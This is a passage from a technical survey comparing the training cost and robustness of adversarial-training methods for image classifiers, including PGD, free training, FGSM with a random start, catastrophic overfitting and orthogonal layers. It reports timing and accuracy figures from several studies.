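| Standard, capped norms | 283 s (1.2) | 547 s (1.7) | 734 s (1.2) |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 2,917 s (12.7) | 2,994 s (9.5) | 9,994 s (15.8) |
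| PGD, ℓ2, capped norms | 3,077 s (13.4) | 3,300 s (10.5) | 6,082 s (9.6) |

If each attack step took as long as a full update, a 15-step attack would make training take 16 times as long. The measured increases for AlexNet and ResNet were well below that and fairly close to the predicted factor of 11. Most of the saving comes from skipping the weight gradients during the attack. Some work, such as loading images and updating the weights, also happens only once per batch. On AlexNet, a one-step attack added 178 seconds to standard training, and a 15-step attack added 179 seconds per step.

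Gupta, Dube and Verma report similar ratios for larger networks in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*. Ten-step PGD training took 6.2 times as long on a ResNet-50 (6.8 hours instead of 1.1) and 6.7 times as long on a WideResNet-28-10 (14.7 hours instead of 2.2). Both ratios are below the predicted 7.7.

Spectral normalisation increased training time by 24% on AlexNet and 73% on ResNet, far more than expected from the amount of arithmetic it adds. This is probably because GPUs are efficient when they apply one operation to many images at once, whereas power iteration consists of many small operations that leave most of the GPU idle. The ResNet has more layers, so it needs more of these operations. However, adding the cap to PGD training made it only 5% slower on AlexNet and 10% slower on ResNet. A correct cap requires running power iteration on the whole convolution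 instead of the kernel, which added at most 11% to the total time.

On Inception, PGD training seems to have taken 39% less time with normalisation, which is odd because normalisation adds work. The runs without normalisation were probably abnormal. In those runs, each attack step took about as long as a full ordinary update, while in the normalised runs it took about half that long, as it did on the other networks. The same thing happened with ℓ∞ attacks, so a single bad run doesn't explain it. Something in the software or the GPU's use of memory may have slowed the unnormalised runs, so these figures are not evidence that normalisation saves time.

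The timings also leave out the search for a good cap. Trying five values with standard training on AlexNet would take about 1,400 seconds, roughly half the time of one PGD run.

### Reusing gradients

PGD training computes many gradients and uses each one only once. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) introduced a way to use each backward pass twice. The method trains on the same batch m times in a row. Each time, one backward pass computes the gradients for both the image and the weights, and training then moves the perturbation one step and updates the weights. To keep total compute close to that of ordinary training, the method runs for only 1/m as many epochs. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a newer fast method, runs free training with eight repeats and ten epochs for comparison, so the network gets as many updates as in 80 ordinary epochs.

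The perturbation also carries over from one batch to the next, even though the images differ. *SORA* relates this to universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on many images. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) saw little reason why an old perturbation should suit new images, and suspected that the benefit came from starting anywhere other than the clean image.

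In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, increasing the number of repeats from two to eight raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 33.4% to 46.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.5% to 86.0%. Training time hardly changed, at 816 minutes with two repeats and 785 with eight. Ten repeats gave no further gain in robustness.

### One step with a random start

Wong and colleagues went back to one-step FGSM training but started each attack from a random point in the box. They also used two general speed-ups, 16-bit arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls so that fewer epochs are needed. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, with the same speed-ups applied to every method. Robust accuracy is measured against 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

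| Training | Time | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 12.4 min | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start, step of 10/255 | 12.2 min | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Free, eight repeats | 20.9 min | 78.38% | 46.18% |
| PGD, seven steps | 68.8 min | 82.46% | 50.69% |

When both methods used the same speed-ups, PGD training did 4.6 percentage points better than one-step training with a random start. Wong and colleagues concluded that one-step training is as effective as PGD training, which is true if the comparison is with Mądry and colleagues' original PGD result of 45.8%.

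Switching to a one-step attack accounted for only a small part of the time saved. The original PGD training took about 83 hours, and a version with other speed-ups took 69 minutes, which is 72 times faster, though on a different network. Replacing the seven attack steps with one then made training another 5.6 times faster. On ImageNet, one-step training reached 43% robust accuracy at 2/255 in 12 hours, compared with 50 hours for free training.

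### Starting with ordinary training

Gupta and colleagues found that PGD attacks are largely wasted early in training. They saved the adversarial examples from each epoch of a PGD training run and tested the finished network on them. It classified the examples from early epochs almost as well as clean images, because those examples had been made to fool the network's earlier weights.

They therefore trained on clean images until the loss levelled off, then switched to PGD. This cut training time by a factor of up to 2.5, with similar or better accuracy on clean images and under attacks of various strengths. At the speeds they measured for the WideResNet, switching at epoch 85 of 155 would reduce training time from 14.7 hours to about 7.8. Switching after the learning rate had dropped, at epoch 100, gave worse accuracy. The shortcut works with any form of adversarial training, including one-step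 methods.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The zero in the table above is a case of catastrophic overfitting, Wong and colleagues' name for the sudden loss of robustness to PGD that one-step training can cause. A random start does not always prevent it. When they increased the step size to 16/255, which pushes every perturbation to a corner of the box, robust accuracy was again zero. Stopping training before the collapse gave a robust accuracy of only 40.38%.

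*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network had lost almost all the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to react to a trigger planted in its training data. In this comparison, the one-step perturbation acts as the trigger.

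The collapse in robustness is easy to miss during training. In Pan's experiments with plain FGSM training, most of it happened within 75 batches. Accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% over the same period, so robustness would have appeared to improve under this weak test. The only warning sign appeared 200–300 batches earlier, when the training attack and PGD began to point in different directions. Images with small margins lost their robustness first.

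Pan and Yao compared the cost and robustness of more than twenty methods on the same networks, with three runs each. The table shows some of these methods. Robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack, and the ± figures are standard deviations between runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10 time | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet time | Tiny-ImageNet robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1,996 s | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 8,109 s | 14.87 ± 3.77% |
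| FGSM, random start | 1,902 s | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 8,129 s | 16.33 ± 0.67% |
| FGSM, stronger noise | 1,941 s | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 8,163 s | 18.79 ± 0.08% |
| Free | 1,979 s | 44.34 ± 0.17% | 8,293 s | 13.51 ± 0.12% |
| Gradient alignment | 5,612 s | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 35,944 s | 17.87 ± 0.19% |
| LIET | 2,605 s | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 11,463 s | 19.88 ± 0.09% |
| PGD, averaged weights | 7,027 s | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 28,573 s | 19.77 ± 0.16% |

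Of the simple remedies, stronger noise gives the most benefit for the training time it adds. *Make Some Noise* (2022) draws the noise from a box larger than the attack budget and treats it as data augmentation, not as part of the attack. This adds almost no training time, and the results vary much less than with an ordinary random start.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's gradient alignment penalises gradients that point in different directions within the box of allowed perturbations. Minimising the penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which takes extra backward passes. On Tiny-ImageNet, these passes made gradient alignment slower than the PGD training it was meant to replace.

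LIET, which removes label information from the attack, matches PGD training in well under half the time. Pan and Yao themselves helped develop LIET, so an independent comparison would be useful. Some other fast methods need much more memory. One that builds its starting points from earlier gradients used 18.6 GB on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 4.6 GB for PGD training.

Ten-step PGD may not detect every failure. Over three runs on CIFAR-10, ELLE, a method that penalises departures from linearity, averaged 50.74% accuracy under ten-step PGD, with a standard deviation of 3.46 points, and 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. The larger spread under AutoAttack suggests that one of the three networks had almost no robustness, even though it performed well under PGD.

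Pan's remedy acts on the weights instead of the attack. After each epoch, Pan measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images. If it falls too far below its best value so far, Pan resets the weights to their running average, which collapses much later or not at all. Pan combined the reset with a one-step method that penalises differences between clean and attacked outputs. Half the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none did with it. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45% on CIFAR-10 and 27.15% on CIFAR-100, about the same as PGD training with averaged weights, with roughly half the computation. The reset doesn't fix plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too.

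### The cost of strict 1-Lipschitz layers

Keeping a layer orthogonal can take far more computation than capping its norm. The table shows the number of operations Prach and colleagues counted for several designs, where c is the number of channels and s is the image width in pixels.

| Layer | Work on the images, compared with an ordinary convolution | Work on the weights grows with |
|---|---|---|
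| Almost orthogonal | same | c³ |
| Convex potential | 2 times | s²c² |
| Skew orthogonal | 5 times in training, 12 times in use | c² |
| Cayley | depends on the kernel size | s²c³ |
| LOT | depends on the kernel size | s²c³ |

LOT orthogonalises the weights with ten rounds of an iterative method and, like the Cayley layer, works on the image's frequencies. It orthogonalises the weights once per batch, so larger batches spread that work over more images. But doubling the number of channels, c, multiplies the work of an ordinary convolution by four and any term in c³ by eight. A LOT layer with 512 channels, a 3 × 3 kernel and a batch of 256 images needs roughly nine times as many operations as an ordinary convolution. That is more than ten-step PGD training needs.

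Memory can be a tighter limit than time. A LOT layer with 64 channels and 32 × 32 images stores about 168 million intermediate numbers for its weights, or about 670 MB, while an ordinary convolution of that size has only 36,864 weights. PGD training avoids this problem because it can discard the intermediate results of each attack step. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 tests, PGD training needed no more memory than FGSM training.

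Most of these designs are fast after training because a program can compute the orthogonal weights once and store them. Skew orthogonal convolutions are slower because they apply twelve convolutions to every image. Prach and colleagues gave all designs the same training time instead of the same number of epochs, so designs with slow layers trained for fewer epochs, and their accuracies reflect this.

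### Sampling noise instead of attacking

A penalty on the local Lipschitz constant could take less compute than PGD training if it didn't have to search for the steepest direction. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* adds random noise to each training image and penalises the network when its output changes too much. It describes this as needing substantially less compute than adversarial training, because drawing noise takes almost none. With one noisy copy per image, the network processes twice as many images, so training should take about twice as long as usual, compared with 7.7 times as long for ten-step PGD.

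Using random noise saves compute, but the noise rarely points in the direction in which the network's output changes fastest. This may be why the penalty added little robustness outside MNIST. Penalties of this kind are therefore not yet a replacement for PGD training.

### The computation behind the best models

The most robust CIFAR-10 networks take a lot of compute to train, even though the images are tiny. Bartoldson and colleagues trained theirs on 500 million images, counting repeats, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. That is a few per cent of what they estimate it took to train Llama 7B, a language model, on a trillion tokens.

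Adversarial training with the TRADES loss takes about 7,822 operations per parameter per image, compared with the usual estimate of six per parameter per token for language models. The attack and the TRADES loss account for a factor of nine of the difference. Most of the rest presumably comes from the convolutions, which reuse each weight at many positions in the image.

Some earlier work wasted computation on networks too large for their data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computation as the previous record holder to train a smaller network on more images, with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million. Its robust accuracy was 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the previous record holder. They also estimate that a network half the most efficient size needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss. The smaller network then takes less computation to run.

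More computation alone does little. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the best accuracy under AutoAttack grew as

computation^0.01

At that rate, a hundred times more computation would raise robust accuracy from 60% to about 63%. Carbon emissions grew almost in proportion to computation, with an exponent of 0.95, so they would rise about 80-fold.

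This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the networks learned from at most a million generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues increased the amount of data along with the size of the network and beat the previous record by 3 points. But their formula also implies that the compute needed rises steeply. They estimate that human-level robustness would take 10³⁰ operations, nearly a billion times as many as their best network used.
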